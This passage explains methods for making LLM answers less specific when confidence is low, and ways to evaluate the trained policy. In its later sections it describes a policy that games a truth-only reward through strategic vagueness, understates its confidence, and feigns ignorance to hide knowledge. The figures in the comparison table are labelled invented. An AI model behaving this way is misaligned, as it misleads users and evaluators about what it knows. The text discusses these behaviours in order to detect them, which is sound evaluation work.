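Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, do this claim by claim. The model splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each one. For any claim below a threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that clears the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. For the bridge, the versions might be:

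| Version | Confidence | Used at a threshold of |
|---|---|---|
| "1887" | 65% | 60% |
| "The 1880s" | 80% | 75% |
| "The late nineteenth century" | 95% | 90% |

A reader who knows that the threshold is 75% can infer from the answer "the 1880s" that the model's confidence is at least 75% for the decade and below 75% for any single year. The reader can infer much less from the same answer if the model was trained on approval.

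To measure how much detail survives, Goren and colleagues count how many people or things would fit a claim. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The information in "born in London" is

1 − ln(20,313) / ln(12,352,844) = 0.39

and "born in England" has 0.28. They tested five models on biographies and other long answers. Averaged over levels of retained information, the error rate was 21% lower on biographies than when they simply deleted doubtful claims, and 13% lower on the other questions. Telling the models to match their level of detail to their certainty worked less well. At the same level of information, those answers had error rates 12 and 10 points higher.

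Turning this measure into a reward, with each true claim scored by the information it contains, doesn't reliably favour the more specific claim. If a model is 65% sure of London and 95% sure of England, "London" scores 0.25 on average and "England" scores 0.26. The reward also gives the model no reason to express doubt, because a hedged "London" scores no higher than a flat one.

Jiang and colleagues make an answer less specific when the model's sampled answers disagree more. They sample 100 answers, start with the most common, and add the nearest alternatives until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. Another model then writes a claim that fits the whole set. They use labelled questions to find the share needed for a given error rate, with a statistical guarantee for similar questions. As the share rose, factuality rose and the measured information in the answers fell steadily.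 On SimpleQA, this method was much more accurate than abstaining on the least certain questions, though it is hard to compare an abstention with a vague true answer on accuracy alone.

At best, these rules produce answers that are honest but vague, so a reader who gets "the 1880s" never learns which year the model rated most likely. The rules also rely on the model's confidence, so any errors in it affect the answers they select. If a developer applied such a rule during training and then rewarded only true answers, the original problem would return, because the policy could get more reward by understating its confidence in "1887". The rule works best on a policy that has already learned to state its confidence under a proper score.

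### Testing the trained policy

Whatever score the designer uses, they can find out what the policy learned by testing it on questions with known answers that were not used in training. The training score is a poor guide because a vague policy may have earned a high one.

The designer should first check whether hedges predict errors, which requires a way to turn words into numbers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a group of language models estimate how much confidence a piece of text conveys, and then measures how well those estimates are calibrated. The designer should also look at low confidence separately, because an average over all answers can hide problems there. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of an untrained Llama model matched its own confidence poorly when that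 confidence was low, and that an earlier training method had not fixed this.

The next step is to press for detail, which can expose needless vagueness just as forcing an answer can expose needless abstention. When the policy answers "the late nineteenth century", the evaluator asks for its best guess at the year. If such guesses are right as often as the years it gives unprompted, the policy could have given a year in the first place.

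The invented figures below show how the results might look for 1,000 questions about opening years. If they always had to name a year, the original policy and both trained policies would each get about 60% right.

| Result | Before training | Honest doubt | Strategic vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a year without a hedge | 95% | 45% | 30% |
| Names a year with a hedge | 3% | 45% | 25% |
| Gives only a range | 2% | 10% | 45% |
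| Right when it doesn't hedge | 61% | 88% | 60% |
| Right when it hedges | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Right when pressed for a year after giving a range | 25% | 20% | 60% |
| Names the right year unprompted, out of all questions | 59% | 58% | 33% |
| Says something true, if 95% of ranges are correct | 61% | 67% | 76% |

A truth-only score measures only the last row, where the vague policy ranks first. The other rows show why that ranking is misleading. Honest training moves the hedges onto the answers most likely to be wrong and keeps nearly all the right years. The vague policy's hedged and unhedged answers are equally accurate, and it replaces almost half of the right years with ranges. More hedging is therefore a warning sign only when it comes with fewer right answers and less detail.

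Following up on 50 ranges is enough for this test, because a true rate of 60% would usually be measured as between 46% and 74%, well above 20%. The test can miss a policy that has learned to feign ignorance, because such a policy may keep saying "I don't know" when pressed. The designer should therefore ask the version from before training the same questions. If that version gives the right year and the new one doesn't, either training damaged the knowledge or the policy is hiding it.

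Another check is to ask again with a reliable document that states the year. A hedge that reflects honest doubt should disappear, while one the policy adds because hedges score well is likely to stay.

Part of this works even on questions that nobody can check. The designer can press the policy for a specific year in 20 separate conversations. If it first answers only "the nineteenth century" but then gives 1887 in 13 of them, it had a more specific estimate, right or wrong, and left it out.
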